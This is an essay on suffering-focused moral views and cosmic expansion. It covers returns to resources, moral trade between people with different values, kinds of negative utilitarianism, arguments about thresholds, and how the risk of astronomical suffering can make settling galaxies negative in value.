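# Suffering-focused values and cosmic expansion: zero or negative returns to resources, and what is left to trade

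## Values that compete for the resources of space

Suffering-focused moral views give preventing suffering priority over creating happiness or other goods. They fit awkwardly into debates about the far future, much of which concern expansion, meaning settling other star systems and galaxies and using their matter and energy. Many moral views treat expansion as an enormous opportunity, but someone with a suffering-focused view may see little or nothing to gain from it and a great deal to fear. This raises a question in moral philosophy about how much an extra galaxy is worth to that person, and one in bargaining theory about what they could agree on with people who want as many galaxies as they can get.

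### How much there is to use

No civilisation could use the whole universe, because the expansion of space is accelerating and even light that leaves Earth today will never reach some galaxies. In *The Edges of Our Universe*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2021) calls the region within reach the affectable universe. It is a sphere around the Earth with a radius of 16.5 billion light years, and it holds less than 5% of the galaxies now observable. About three more galaxies become unreachable each year. These figures assume the standard cosmological model, in which the acceleration continues for ever, and Ord warns that the limits would need to be recalculated if that model turned out to be badly wrong.

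The philosopher William MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, puts the number of galaxies in the sphere at 20 billion, with some 10²² stars. At a loss of three galaxies a year, a century of delay would forfeit about 300 galaxies, or one or two parts in a hundred million. Dividing the galaxies could still become urgent, however. MacAskill thinks that the first wave of settlement may capture nearly everything that will ever be available, since a star system may be easier to defend than to seize. If so, the initial allocation would be more or less permanent.

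The standard argument that idle galaxies are a moral loss comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003). The Virgo Supercluster, the large group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, has roughly 10¹³ stars. If ten billion people could live around an average star, the supercluster could hold 10²³ people at a time. If a life lasts about a century, every second of delay in settling the supercluster loses more than ten trillion potential lives. The loss is greater if minds can run on computers. Bostrom assumes that a civilisation could use one star to power 10⁴² operations per second and that one human brain needs 10¹⁷, which brings the loss to about 10²⁹ lives per second. The argument depends only on these figures being huge, so they don't have to be exact.

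This looks like a case for hurry, but Bostrom draws a different lesson. Galaxies last for billions of years, while the delays that anyone could now cause or prevent last for years or decades. So it matters far more whether settlement ever happens than when it starts. By a utilitarian reckoning, cutting existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than 10 million years. (An existential risk is a risk of a disaster that would wipe out intelligent life from Earth or permanently and drastically cut down what it could become.)

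The argument works equally well for non-utilitarians who value friendship, beauty or noble character, so long as value adds up across people and does not shrink merely because it comes later. It assumes that future lives would be worth living, which Bostrom calls a weak assumption, since most people suppose that even present lives usually are. It also assumes that a good life that never starts counts as a loss, which some views deny. On a person-affecting view, which holds that duties are owed mainly to people who exist or will come to exist, extinction is bad because it cuts short the lives of its victims. Leaving the galaxies empty makes extinction no worse, except to the extent that people alive now might have lived long enough to enjoy them.

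### Returns to resources

How much reason a moral view gives to acquire distant galaxies depends on its returns to resources, meaning how much value each extra unit adds. On a linear view, each galaxy adds the same value, so 100 galaxies are worth 100 times as much as one. On a concave view, each extra galaxy adds less than the one before. If value grows with the square root of the number of galaxies, for example, 100 galaxies are worth only 10 times as much as one. On a convex view, each extra galaxy adds more than the one before, and if value grows with the square of the number, 100 galaxies are worth 10,000 times as much as one.

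The shape also determines which gambles are better according to a view. The table compares a guaranteed 50 galaxies with a coin toss for all 100 or none.

| Returns | Value of *n* galaxies | 50 for certain | Coin toss for 100 or none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | *n* | 50 | 50 |
| Concave | √*n* | 7.1 | 5 |
| Convex | *n*² | 2,500 | 5,000 |

Someone with a linear view is indifferent between the guarantee and the coin toss, someone with a concave view prefers the guarantee, and someone with a convex view prefers the coin toss. MacAskill considers convex views very implausible, partly because they imply accepting a high risk of extinction for a chance of settling space slightly faster.

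Total utilitarianism, on which the value of an outcome is the sum of the wellbeing in it, is the standard example of a linear view. On this view, by MacAskill's count, an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve one 20-billionth of the possible value.

Common-sense moral views seem nothing like this. MacAskill describes a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion people at any time, all of them very happy, free to live as they like, and at peace, with an unspoilt Earth and hardly any suffering among animals. Many people would say that the future could not get much better than that. Their values are satiable, meaning that a small share of the available resources satisfies them almost completely. For example, suppose the value of *n* galaxies, as a fraction of the maximum possible value, is *n* / (*n* + 0.01). The first galaxy then provides 99% of the maximum, and the other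 20 billion together add the remaining 1%.

The fiercest competition for remote galaxies will therefore be among people whose returns to resources fall slowly or not at all. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay in the same series as MacAskill's, makes this point about a society millions of times richer than today's. Once people have all the comfort they can use, they will probably spend their spare wealth on whatever they can still want more of. That might be the good of others, but it might equally be 2,000 years of personal bliss instead of 1,000, or a collection of galaxies owned for the sake of owning them. Forethought estimates that today's billionaires give away around $50 billion a year, about 6% of what their wealth could earn them. This is weak evidence about what anyone would do with a galaxy, but it counts against the assumption that great wealth turns people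 into altruists.

### Moral trade

People with different values can trade with one another instead of fighting over resources or trying to convert each other. The theory of how they might do so on moral grounds owes much to *Moral Trade* (Ord, 2015), whose central example is small and domestic.

Victoria is a vegetarian who wants to reduce the suffering of farmed animals. She also cares about poverty, but much less, and gives about $100 a year to fight it. Her friend Paul gives 10% of his income to organisations that help the world's poorest people. He does not think that animals matter morally, and he usually eats meat because it is slightly more convenient. They agree that Paul will become a vegetarian and Victoria will start giving 1% of her income to fight poverty. Either can end the deal at any time, and they trust each other enough to check only once a year.

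The trade makes the world better by both Paul's values and Victoria's, though neither has changed the other's mind. Paul would not have given up meat for the animals' sake, but he is happy to do it if several hundred dollars a year goes to the poor in return. Victoria would not have given 1% for the sake of the poor alone, but doing so roughly doubles the good she does for animals.

Ord defines moral trade as trade made possible by differences in the parties' moral views. This includes paying a stranger to stop eating meat, where the payer gains morally and the stranger gains money. The trades that matter most for the future of space are those in which each party thinks the deal makes the world better, or at least no worse, by its own moral view.

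Victoria and Paul could trade easily because Paul had no objection to animals doing well. But people with opposing goals can also trade. In another of Ord's examples, Rebecca is about to give $1,000 to a gun rights charity and Christopher the same amount to a gun control charity. Their gifts would roughly cancel out. Both like Oxfam, so they agree to give it the whole $2,000 instead. The deal requires only a third use of the money that both prefer to the stalemate.

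In bargaining theory, the disagreement point is what each party gets if no deal is made. Nobody who is free to refuse will accept terms worse than that, so Rebecca will compare any offer with the two cancelling donations, not with a world in which Christopher has never heard of gun control. The disagreement point rules out some deals and affects how well each party does from the rest.

### The Milky Way bargain

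Forethought applies the idea to the whole accessible universe. In its example, most people hold common-sense values and a smaller group are total utilitarians. The majority takes the Milky Way and builds a common-sense utopia there, which gives it nearly everything it wanted. The utilitarians give up only that one galaxy of the 20 billion within reach, and they fill the rest with as much wellbeing as they can.

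The utilitarians gain far more from this deal than the majority does. Suppose they are 1% of the population and that, without a deal, each group would control its proportionate share of every galaxy. The utilitarians would then get 1% of what they hoped for, whereas the deal gives them nearly all of it, almost a hundred times as much. The majority's position barely changes, and may even worsen slightly. On the satiable curve above, going from nearly all the galaxies to just one takes the majority from almost 100% of what it wants to 99%. The utilitarians therefore have to offer something more. They could give up their 1% of the Milky Way, which would appeal to people who care about the home galaxy in particular. They could also offer goods that the majority can enjoy soon, within the lifetimes of people now living. Forethought lists both location and timing among the things that different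 groups are likely to value differently, and because the majority gives up so little, the utilitarians need not offer much.

Most of the room for trade depends on the two groups having different returns to resources. If both are linear and each has its own exacting idea of the best use of a galaxy, whatever one gains the other loses, and they may do no better by bargaining than by keeping what they have. This is true even if their values look similar. Forethought imagines two people who both prize worship but are devoted to different gods. Each would find it easier to make a deal with an environmentalist than with the other. The exception is that a single use of resources might serve both views, such as a society whose members are both very blissful and very wise, which would satisfy hedonists and people who value wisdom. Forethought doubts that two linear views will often overlap in this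 way.

### The party that wants neither share

Both parties to the Milky Way bargain want something done with the galaxies. A third party might hold a suffering-focused view. Under strict negative utilitarianism, the most extreme version, only suffering counts, so a galaxy full of happy people is no better than an empty one. Other versions are less severe, but nobody who holds any of these views has the utilitarians' reason for wanting 20 billion galaxies, and all of them have a reason to worry about what will happen there.

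An s-risk is a risk of suffering on a cosmically significant scale. Anthony DiGiovanni, in *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks*, describes several ways in which expansion could cause such suffering without anyone wanting it. An interstellar civilisation might exploit sentient minds to do its computing, run detailed simulations of evolution containing creatures that feel pain, or spread wildlife to other planets without considering the animals' welfare. Althaus and Gloor (2019), in *Reducing risks of astronomical suffering*, argue more generally that surviving and spreading into space does not guarantee a utopia, and that colonisation by humans or artificial intelligence could produce astronomical amounts of suffering.

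Even a small failure could create a vast amount of suffering. If one part in a billion of the resources in 20 billion galaxies went to lives of misery, that would amount to 20 galaxies of misery. A total utilitarian could regret this and still call the future a triumph, because the happiness elsewhere would outweigh it many times over. Someone who does not accept that happiness in one place makes up for agony in another cannot reason this way. MacAskill acknowledges that, from some suffering-focused perspectives, widespread settlement might be a moral catastrophe however people divided up the stars, and the only good outcome might be to keep most of the accessible cosmos as a permanent nature preserve, leaving unused the resources that Bostrom would count as wasted.

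Ord waits until the end of *Moral Trade* to ask whether a trade might be bad in the eyes of people who had no part in it. For the Milky Way bargain, that question comes first. If the two expansionist groups would otherwise have blocked each other and left the far galaxies empty, their compromise is a disaster for a suffering-focused third party. If they would have settled everything anyway, whether the deal helps or harms that party depends on which group runs the galaxies with less suffering. Giving the third party a share, the usual remedy for being left out of a bargain, does little good here. A suffering-focused party could keep a thousand galaxies of its own empty, but the other 20 billion would fill up as before. It mainly wants others to use less, or to use what they take more safely, so it has to find something that would persuade them to agree.

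## Suffering-focused views and what each says about a flawless expansion

What a suffering-focused party would ask of expansionists depends on why it objects to expansion. It may object only to the suffering that settlement could cause, or it may see no point even in settlement that goes perfectly. To tell these views apart, we can ask whether the world would be better if settlers filled an empty galaxy with happy people who never suffered, and nothing changed anywhere else.

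A total utilitarian would count a flawless expansion as a gain. People with suffering-focused views disagree about its value, and only some of them would put it at exactly zero.

### Four kinds of negative utilitarianism

In *Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian* (2013), an essay meant to talk friends out of the theory, Ord distinguishes four kinds of negative utilitarianism. On all four, the right act is the one with the best outcome, but they differ over which outcomes are best. In the table, *H* is the total happiness in the world (Ord uses "happiness" for anything that makes life good) and *S* is the total suffering. The flawless galaxy increases *H* and leaves *S* unchanged.

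| Kind | How outcomes rank | The flawless galaxy |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute | Only suffering counts, so less *S* is better | Adds nothing |
| Lexical | Less *S* is better, whatever the cost in *H*; if *S* is equal, more *H* is better | An improvement, but only as a tie-breaker |
| Lexical threshold | No amount of *H* makes up for suffering beyond a certain point; enough *H* makes up for lesser suffering | An improvement |
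| Weak | By *H* − *wS*, where *w* is greater than 1 | An improvement, at a discount |

The absolute kind is strict negative utilitarianism under another name, and on it 20 billion flawless galaxies would add as little as one.

A lexical ranking that puts suffering first compares worlds by happiness only if they tie on suffering. The worlds with and without the flawless galaxy do tie, so the galaxy's happiness makes the world better. But even 20 billion such galaxies would not justify one extra pinprick. A commenter on the forum post *Against Negative Utilitarianism* has a similar attitude. They would probably be willing to create extra people to feel bliss if this harmed nobody, but are unsure that the bliss would justify even a moderate harm.

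On lexical threshold views, the galaxy counts as good in the ordinary way, because it contains no suffering that could reach the threshold. This holds even if there is unbearable suffering elsewhere, which the galaxy can't make up for but doesn't add to.

The value of a flawless galaxy on a suffering-focused view depends on why happiness fails to outweigh the worst suffering. The philosopher Simon Knutsson (2016) describes a version in which the value of happiness has a ceiling. If all the happiness in the world can never be worth more than 1 million units, it can outweigh suffering of 500,000 units but never suffering of 2 million. Flawless galaxies would then add less and less value. For example, if *n* of them were worth 1 million × *n* / (*n* + 1) units, the first would add 500,000 units and the tenth only about 9,000.

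For the weak kind, the table shows the simplest case, a constant exchange rate. The weight *w* multiplies only suffering, so the discount appears when someone has to choose between creating the galaxy and preventing suffering. If *w* is 10, creating a galaxy with 1,000 units of happiness is worth as much as preventing 100 units of suffering, whereas a total utilitarian would equate it with preventing 1,000. Returns to resources are still linear despite this discount.

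Ord also describes people who focus on suffering without holding any of these theories. They are classical utilitarians (total utilitarians who count happiness and suffering equally) who think relieving suffering is usually the more effective way to do good, which Ord considers perfectly reasonable. They would value the flawless galaxy in full.

Knutsson lists several mainstream philosophers who have supported negative utilitarianism or something close to it, though Ord knew of none who had ever supported it. Magnus Vinding, in the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Point-by-point critique of Ord's "Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian"* (2022), finds academic work close to each of Ord's four kinds: absolute (Christoph Fehige), lexical (Clark Wolf), threshold (Joseph Mendola), and weak (Gustaf Arrhenius and Krister Bykvist).

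### Goodness as the absence of problems

A flawless expansion also has zero value under some views other than absolute negative utilitarianism. An axiology is a theory of which outcomes are better than others, and it leaves open what anyone ought to do. Teo Ajantaival (2024) calls axiologies "minimalist" if they have the form "the less this, the better", where "this" might be suffering or frustrated preferences. Under these axiologies, nothing is good in itself, and friendship and music are valuable because they prevent or relieve problems such as loneliness and stress.

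If the best possible state is one without problems, an empty galaxy is already in that state. Knutsson and Vinding, in a joint introduction to suffering-focused ethics, call empty space "unproblematic, flawless, and peaceful". They reject the usual scale for the quality of a life, which has a neutral point in the middle and positive lives above it. Their scale has flawlessness at the top and only flawed lives below, so a perfect life can at best match empty space. Vinding was once a classical utilitarian who regarded the absence of sentient beings as tragic, according to an essay in the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Essays on Suffering-Focused Ethics* (2023).

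Minimalist views therefore assign zero value to a settled galaxy, so long as it is free of whatever the particular view counts as a problem. Freedom from suffering may not be enough. On a view that counts frustrated preferences, one unfulfilled wish is a problem even if the settler who dies with it lived in bliss. Other minimalist views count ruined life projects and violations of autonomy, whether or not anyone feels them. By those standards, a galaxy of happy people could be slightly worse than an empty one.

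*Exit Duty Generator* (Häyry 2023) sets out a "conflict-responsive" negative utilitarianism in which autonomy is central. It recognises two fundamental needs, to avoid suffering and to run one's own life, and gives positive values no moral weight. If a course of action frustrates a fundamental need, and those affected neither accept this nor can avoid it by themselves, others have a provisional duty to help. But if helping would frustrate someone else's fundamental needs, Häyry leaves the case to a wider ethical analysis.

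Having children is a conflict of this kind. Would-be parents need to decide for themselves, but any child they have will suffer to some extent and will sometimes lack control over its own life. Häyry concludes that they have a strong duty not to reproduce, subject to the wider analysis. In the flawless galaxy, if children also run their own lives, nothing on their side of the conflict counts against having them. Their happiness still adds nothing, but stopping the settlers would frustrate the settlers' autonomy, so Häyry's theory gives a reason to leave them alone. *On Matti Häyry's Exit Duty Generator*, a reply, argues that negative utilitarianism does not need this reform on theoretical grounds, provided that suffering includes more than physical pain.

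### Making happy people

Another route to a similar answer runs through the ethics of creating people. Many people find two claims plausible:

1. Creating someone whose life would be miserable makes the world worse.
2. Creating someone whose life would be happy makes the world neither better nor worse.

Together these form an asymmetry about creating people. They are compatible with thinking that happiness is good, since making an existing person happier is still an improvement. Only creating extra happy people is neutral, and the flawless galaxy consists entirely of such people.

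However, calling a filled galaxy neutral cannot mean that it is exactly as good as an empty one. Suppose the same settlers could have either good lives or wonderful ones. If both versions of the galaxy were exactly as good as an empty one, they would be equally good. But the wonderful version is better, since everyone in it is better off. Defenders of the asymmetry can say instead that the filled and empty galaxies are on a par, meaning that neither is better and that a modest improvement to one does not make it better than the other. They then cannot assign the filled galaxy a value of zero and add that to other gains and losses.

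The main objection to neutrality is that it implies a utopia is no better than a lifeless rock. Critics add that most people are glad to have come into existence. Defenders answer that people who never exist miss nothing, and that a person can be grateful for being alive without thinking it was important for someone to create them.

### Why suffering might come first

Ord traces negative utilitarianism to the philosopher Karl Popper, who wrote in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945) that "human suffering makes a direct moral appeal, namely, the appeal for help", and that someone who is doing well makes no such appeal for more happiness. Popper also denied that pain is just negative pleasure, and concluded that one person's pleasure cannot outweigh another's pain. R. N. Smart coined the term "negative utilitarianism" in 1958, in a reply arguing that the principle would favour destroying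 the world.

Ord reads Popper as offering a rule of thumb for public policy. Vinding objects that the passage is a general claim about ethics and that Popper sets out the policy principles elsewhere in the book. Both agree that Popper was not a utilitarian.

Whichever reading is right, the remark doesn't settle whether a flawless galaxy would be better than an empty one. An empty galaxy has nobody in it to appeal for anything, which is a good reason to think that filling it isn't urgent. But the conclusion that filling it would add no value requires a further premise, that an outcome can't be better unless someone needed it.

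Knutsson and Vinding come closer to supplying one. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. When someone fails to prevent severe suffering, there is a victim, who suffers harm and a moral wrong.
2. When someone fails to create happiness, there is no victim.
3. A failure without a victim is not a moral failure of a comparable kind, and perhaps not a moral failure at all.
4. So preventing severe suffering matters more than creating happiness.

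The second premise is easiest to accept when applied to people who would otherwise never exist, and harder when applied to existing people who miss out on something wonderful. The main disagreement is over the third. A total utilitarian thinks the loss of a good future can be enormous even if nobody is left to mind it.

Knutsson and Vinding also appeal to consent. People in agony often judge that nothing could make up for their suffering, and others, such as animals, can't give a judgement. If victims' judgement deserves respect, bystanders shouldn't declare that happiness elsewhere makes the victims' suffering acceptable. This is a serious argument for a lexical threshold, but it doesn't apply to a galaxy without victims.

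Ajantaival argues against what he calls the offsetting premise, the assumption that enough good things can always make up for any bad ones. It implies that a person who suffers unbearable agony for any length of time could, with enough bliss added, be better off than someone whose life is completely untroubled. He thinks its defenders have never properly justified it. But a person can reject the premise and still think happiness is good, as lexical negative utilitarians do. The case for giving happiness no independent value rests more on simplicity and explanation, because a minimalist needs only one kind of value and can explain the appeal of most apparent goods by the trouble they prevent.

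The claim that suffering has priority is therefore separate from the claim that happiness has no positive value, and most of the arguments support only the first. Knutsson and Vinding accept both, but say that their suffering-focused views don't depend on the second, which they acknowledge is controversial.

### Objections to giving happiness little or no weight

Ord objects to absolute negative utilitarianism with a case that is close to the reverse of the flawless galaxy. A utopia full of love and joy, and free of suffering, is about to lose almost all its happiness, leaving its people with the mild pleasures of muzak and potatoes, an image Ord borrows from the philosopher Derek Parfit. One person can prevent this. An absolute negative utilitarian is indifferent to whether that person does, and Ord therefore considers the theory "devastatingly callous".

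Vinding replies that words like "threat" and "loss" suggest disappointed people, but by assumption nobody in the reduced world is disappointed or even bored. Vinding also objects that starting from the utopia favours the status quo, and would rather start with no world and choose between creating blissful people and creating perfectly untroubled people. Choosing the untroubled world is then less clearly a mistake.

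Vinding's starting point is the appropriate one for a galaxy that nobody has settled, and it makes indifference easier to accept. But many people who compare the two worlds side by side, with no loss involved, will still think the blissful one is better, and that judgment is inconsistent with the absolute view.

Ord expected nearly everyone to retreat from the absolute view to the lexical one, and offered a second case against the lexical view. Someone in the utopia pricks a thumb on a thorn while smelling a rose, and finds the scent well worth the pain. If the only way to avoid the prick were to reduce everyone to muzak and potatoes, a lexical negative utilitarian would have to do it. Knutsson and Vinding quote a similar case from the philosopher Thomas Hurka, in which the choice is between nothing at all and a world of billions of ecstatic people, one of whom has a brief toothache. Vinding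 answers that the person at the moment of pain is a victim, and that pleasure at some other moment may not make up for the pain. This is coherent, but it requires setting aside the judgement of the person who smelled the rose, which is hard to reconcile with the appeal to victims' own judgements.

Many objections to negative utilitarianism also apply in some form to classical utilitarianism. In *Against negative utilitarianism* (2022), the philosopher Johan Gustafsson looks for one that doesn't. His main case, which Vinding describes and answers in the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to Gustafsson's "Against Negative Utilitarianism"* (2022), compares two outcomes for the same people. In one, everyone has a century of pure bliss followed by a pinprick. In the other, one person is tortured for a century while everyone else feels neither pleasure nor pain. If the population is large enough,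 the pinpricks add up to more pain than the torture, so a negative utilitarian who adds up pain has to choose the torture. Yet the blissful outcome seems better by almost any standard. It is more equal, the worst-off person is better off, and everyone would presumably prefer it.

Vinding replies that this works only against people who think tiny pains can add up to something worse than torture. Someone who gives lexical priority to extreme suffering would choose the bliss. Vinding offers a counterpart for classical utilitarians. In one outcome, everyone has a neutral century. In the other, one person endures a century of torture, while everyone else has 50 years of torture, 50 years of equally intense pleasure, and one tiny extra pleasure. With enough people, the tiny pleasures add up to so much that a classical utilitarian has to choose the mass torture. In a small informal survey that Vinding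 cites, about 45% of 99 respondents said they would not endure even one minute of intense suffering for any number of extra happy years.

Both examples depend on adding up trivial experiences until they outweigh agony, so they count more against that kind of addition than against either theory's treatment of happiness. But Gustafsson's case is uncomfortable for the absolute view even without the torture and the pinpricks, because an absolute negative utilitarian still has no preference between a century of bliss for everyone and a century of nothing in particular.

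### Objections to giving suffering extra weight

Weak negative utilitarians avoid all this, since they count happiness as a gain. Ord objects that their theory may be meaningless. Saying that suffering matters ten times as much as happiness requires a common scale for the two. If the units measure moral importance, a unit of suffering and a unit of happiness matter equally by definition, and the theory is just classical utilitarianism. If the units measure how much an experience contributes to someone's wellbeing, the theory makes sense, but following it will sometimes make everyone worse off. Suppose each person wants to accept 5 units of suffering in return for 10 units of happiness. Each would be better off by 5 units, but with a weight of 10 on suffering, the exchange counts as 10 − 50 = −40 and is therefore wrong under the theory.

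Ord regards this as the main argument against every kind of negative utilitarianism, and supports it with everyday examples, such as putting up with hard work to buy nicer food or sprinting for a bus to reach the theatre on time. Knutsson doubts that such examples involve trading suffering for happiness, because exercise and a good job prevent a great deal of later misery, and missing the play would itself be unpleasant. Knutsson offers a cleaner case, in which someone lets a medical company make them ill for a short time and spends the fee on upgrading from a decent sparkling wine to champagne. It does not seem absurd to call that a bad trade.

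The dilemma about units has a way out. Vinding suggests measuring happiness and suffering by how intense they feel, and Knutsson suggests counting just noticeable differences. On either scale, a unit of suffering could outweigh a unit of happiness both morally and for the person who has them. The theory would then never condemn an exchange that really benefits everyone. Its defenders would have to accept that people who gladly accept suffering in exchange for happiness are sometimes wrong about their own good, and they would need some confidence that happiness and suffering share a scale of intensity. Knutsson has doubts about that, but points out that classical utilitarians need a common scale too. The dispute affects the size of *w* but not its sign, so a flawless galaxy is a gain either way.

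### Whether anything can offset agony

The hardest questions are about thresholds. Ord's argument against them has five steps:

1. There is a long series of pains from extreme agony down to a pinprick, each barely distinguishable from the next.
2. A million people suffering at one level is only finitely many times as bad as a million suffering at the level below.
3. So a million people in agony is only finitely many times as bad as a million pinpricks and, by reducing the number of people in the same way, as one pinprick.
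4. Some amount of happiness, perhaps one happy year, makes up for a pinprick.
5. The value of happiness can grow without limit, so some amount of happiness makes up for a million people in agony.

A suffering-focused reader can reject different steps of the argument, each with a different consequence for the flawless galaxy. Someone who denies step 4 is left with either the absolute view, on which the galaxy adds nothing, or the lexical view, on which it only breaks a tie. Someone who denies step 5 can adopt Knutsson's ceiling, with returns that diminish towards zero. Someone who denies step 2 can give the galaxy full value, but has to explain how agony becomes incomparably worse than something that feels almost the same.

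Knutsson explains that the boundary may be vague, just as some people are bald and others are not, though no single hair makes the difference. A threshold requires only that some suffering is worse than any number of certain lesser evils, not that agony is "infinitely" bad. Vinding adds that Ord assumes from the start that the value of every experience is an ordinary number that can be added to the others, which believers in thresholds deny.

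Gustafsson makes the same point with another choice. In one outcome, everyone has a century of bliss, after which one person has the briefest and mildest pain that counts as severe. In the other, everyone has a century of pain just short of severe. A sharp threshold at "severe" requires choosing the century of pain. Vinding replies that the threshold might lie between pain and mere discomfort, in which case the century is less dreadful than it sounds, or that it might not be sharp. The second reply seems better, since a sharp line looks arbitrary wherever it falls.

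There is also a formal argument for thresholds. Andreas Mogensen's *The weight of suffering* (2022) shows that plausible principles lead to one. The first main premise is that some number of terrible lives is worse than any number of lives that are only just not worth living. The second is that adding any population of happy people makes the world worse if enough lives not worth living come with it. The second premise implies that adding a happy population of any size makes the world worse if enough slightly bad lives are added too. The first implies that adding the terrible lives instead of the slightly bad ones would be worse still. So no happy population is large enough to make up for that number of terrible lives. Mogensen presents this as a puzzle and does not endorse the conclusion. Nebel's *Totalism Without Repugnance* develops a threshold theory to let people add up wellbeing without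 concluding that enough mediocre lives are better than any number of excellent ones.

In 2025 the debate turned to whether utilitarians can accept a threshold, and defenders of thresholds argued that they can. Utilitarianism requires adding up everyone's welfare, but the total could be a pair of numbers, the first for extreme suffering and the second for everything else, with the second compared only if the first numbers are equal. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's standard theorem that rational preferences fit a single numerical scale assumes continuity, which means that for any good, middling and terrible outcome, some gamble between the good and the terrible is exactly as attractive as getting the middling one for certain. Someone who refuses every gamble that involves torture violates this assumption but is still consistent, and nobody could exploit them through a series of trades.

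Consistency does not make the view true. Its defenders mainly rely on a thought experiment in which you live through every life in the world, one after another. They ask whether any amount of later happiness would be worth 70 years of the worst possible torture. *Against Lexical Suffering Focused Utilitarianism* criticizes the view, but explains its appeal by comparing refusing this trade to refusing any amount of money to give up a person you love.

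The blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *Infinite Dust Specks Are Worse Than One Torture*, replied with a version of Ord's series that doesn't mention happiness. Boiling one person in water at 200 degrees is torture. Boiling 100 people at 199.99 degrees is surely worse, and boiling 10,000 people at 199.98 degrees is worse again. If this continues, and if "worse than" carries over from each step to the next, an enormous number of people in mildly uncomfortable water is worse than one person boiling. The same argument can be made about duration, by repeatedly taking a second off a ten-minute pain while multiplying the number of victims. To stop the series, someone has to say that at some point an imperceptible reduction in pain outweighs a vast increase in the number of people who suffer it.

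Absolute negative utilitarians can accept this conclusion, since they add up pains and can agree that enough dust specks are worse than a torture. The conclusion is a problem for threshold views because of Ord's step 4. If happiness can make up for a dust speck, and enough dust specks are worse than a torture, it is hard to deny that happiness can make up for the torture.

Bentham's Bulldog also raises a problem about risk from the philosopher Michael Huemer. If torture is incomparably worse than a stubbed toe, then even the tiniest chance of preventing one torture is worth more than sparing everyone on Earth a stubbed toe. Some defenders of thresholds accept this, arguing that a one-in-ten-billion chance of torture in exchange for one blissful life is as objectionable as a certain torture in exchange for ten billion blissful lives. But few people could live by a rule that let the remotest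 chance of agony settle every decision. Bentham's Bulldog also suspects that the intuition behind thresholds comes from a failure to grasp large numbers, since people will pay about as much to save 2,000 birds as 200,000. The same failure may explain why some people feel sure that no amount of happiness could outweigh agony.

It is also hard to decide where the threshold should be. If only the worst torture lies beyond it, a believer has to accept vast amounts of slightly milder suffering to avoid a little of the worst torture. If a broken hip lies beyond it, the view is almost the same as absolute negative utilitarianism whenever there is any serious suffering. Defenders have tried to soften the jump by supposing that the happiness needed to offset suffering rises without limit as the suffering nears the threshold. A person might then think that offsetting an hour of cluster headache pain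 takes more happy lives than 20 billion galaxies could hold. In practice that person has more in common with someone who thinks nothing could offset the pain than with a utilitarian who thinks one happy month would, though all three would welcome the flawless galaxy.

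## How the risk of suffering turns a zero return negative

Imagining a flawless galaxy helps distinguish suffering-focused views, but any real settlement carries some risk of suffering. For someone who thinks a flawless galaxy has zero value, that risk makes the value of a real one negative. People who would welcome a flawless galaxy may also reject a real one, depending on how much suffering they expect and how heavily they weigh it.

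### The break-even weight

Suppose that settling one more galaxy yields *h* units of happiness and *b* units of suffering in expectation. If *w* is again the weight on suffering, the galaxy's value is

*h* − *wb*

This is zero when *w* = *h*/*b*. Anyone who gives suffering less weight than that gains from each extra galaxy, and anyone who gives it more weight loses.

"In expectation" means that each possible outcome counts in proportion to its probability. The value of *b* is the same whether 1% of a galaxy's people are sure to be miserable or there is a 1% chance that all of them will be, so the formula covers both routine neglect and rare catastrophe.

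The table shows a galaxy with 99 parts happiness to 1 part suffering, for which the break-even weight is 99.

| Weight on suffering | Value of one galaxy | Value of 20 billion galaxies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98 | 1,960 billion |
| 10 | 89 | 1,780 billion |
| 99 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 | −1 | −20 billion |
| 1,000 | −901 | −18,020 billion |

Improving galaxies can change the sign of the total, while adding more of them only increases its magnitude. If suffering fell from 1% to 0.5%, the break-even weight would rise from 99 to 199, and a person with a weight of 100 would go from losing 1 unit per galaxy to gaining 49.5.

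Strict negative utilitarians leave out *h*. For them the galaxy's value is −*b*, so any expected suffering, even one part in a billion, makes the return negative. Lexical negative utilitarians reach the same conclusion, because a settled galaxy will hardly ever tie with an empty one on expected suffering. People who believe in a threshold also reach it if there is any chance of suffering beyond the threshold, unless they ignore very small probabilities.

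If the value of happiness has a ceiling, a small expansion can be good while a large enough one is worse than none. In the earlier example, *n* flawless galaxies were worth 1 million × *n* / (*n* + 1) units. Suppose each galaxy also brings 10,000 units of suffering. The ninth galaxy adds about 11,100 units of happiness, but the tenth adds only about 9,100, so the best number of galaxies is nine. At 99, the suffering cancels all the happiness, and any larger civilisation is worse than none. Someone with this view could sincerely support a modest expansion and oppose a vast one of the same quality.

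### How much suffering to expect

Tomasik (2011), in *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering*, argues that harnessing more of a star's energy could lead to a great deal of suffering. Life on a planet captures only a tiny fraction of that energy. A civilisation that harnessed the rest could run vastly more computation, some of it sentient, and this would increase total suffering unless suffering was extremely rare in those computations. Tomasik worries less about settlers making other planets habitable, which would take thousands of years, than about digital minds, which don't need habitable planets and would probably arrive much sooner.

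Tomasik puts the chance that colonisation by humans or their successors would cause more suffering than it reduces at about 70%. The figure is a personal judgement, first written down in 2011 and kept in the latest revision, from 2019. It leaves out happiness and any deals that suffering reducers might strike. It also doesn't by itself show that colonisation would increase expected suffering, since the reductions in the other 30% of cases could in principle be enormous. Tomasik thinks they would not be, because even a universe full of suffering wildlife would hold far less suffering than the computers that could replace it.

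Gloor (2018), in *Cause prioritization for downside-focused value systems*, draws on history instead. Large-scale suffering has come from natural selection, economic competition, hatred of outsiders, indifference, war and sadism. Any particular route from these to a cosmic disaster may be unlikely, but people tend to underestimate the chance that at least one of many unlikely events will happen. If ten independent dangers each have a 2% chance of occurring, the chance of at least one is 18%. Gloor also argues that the absence of a third world war should give us little comfort. If a few gigantic events account for most of the harm in history, a quiet period is only weak evidence that another such event won't happen.

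These arguments give good reason to think *b* is above zero, but not that it is large compared with *h*. Gloor expects most futures with space colonisation to be mixed, and thinks the very best outcomes are much more likely than the very worst because people will try to bring about the best ones. Even so, Gloor guessed that a future with close to maximum happiness was about 40 times less likely than all colonised futures with much less happiness combined.

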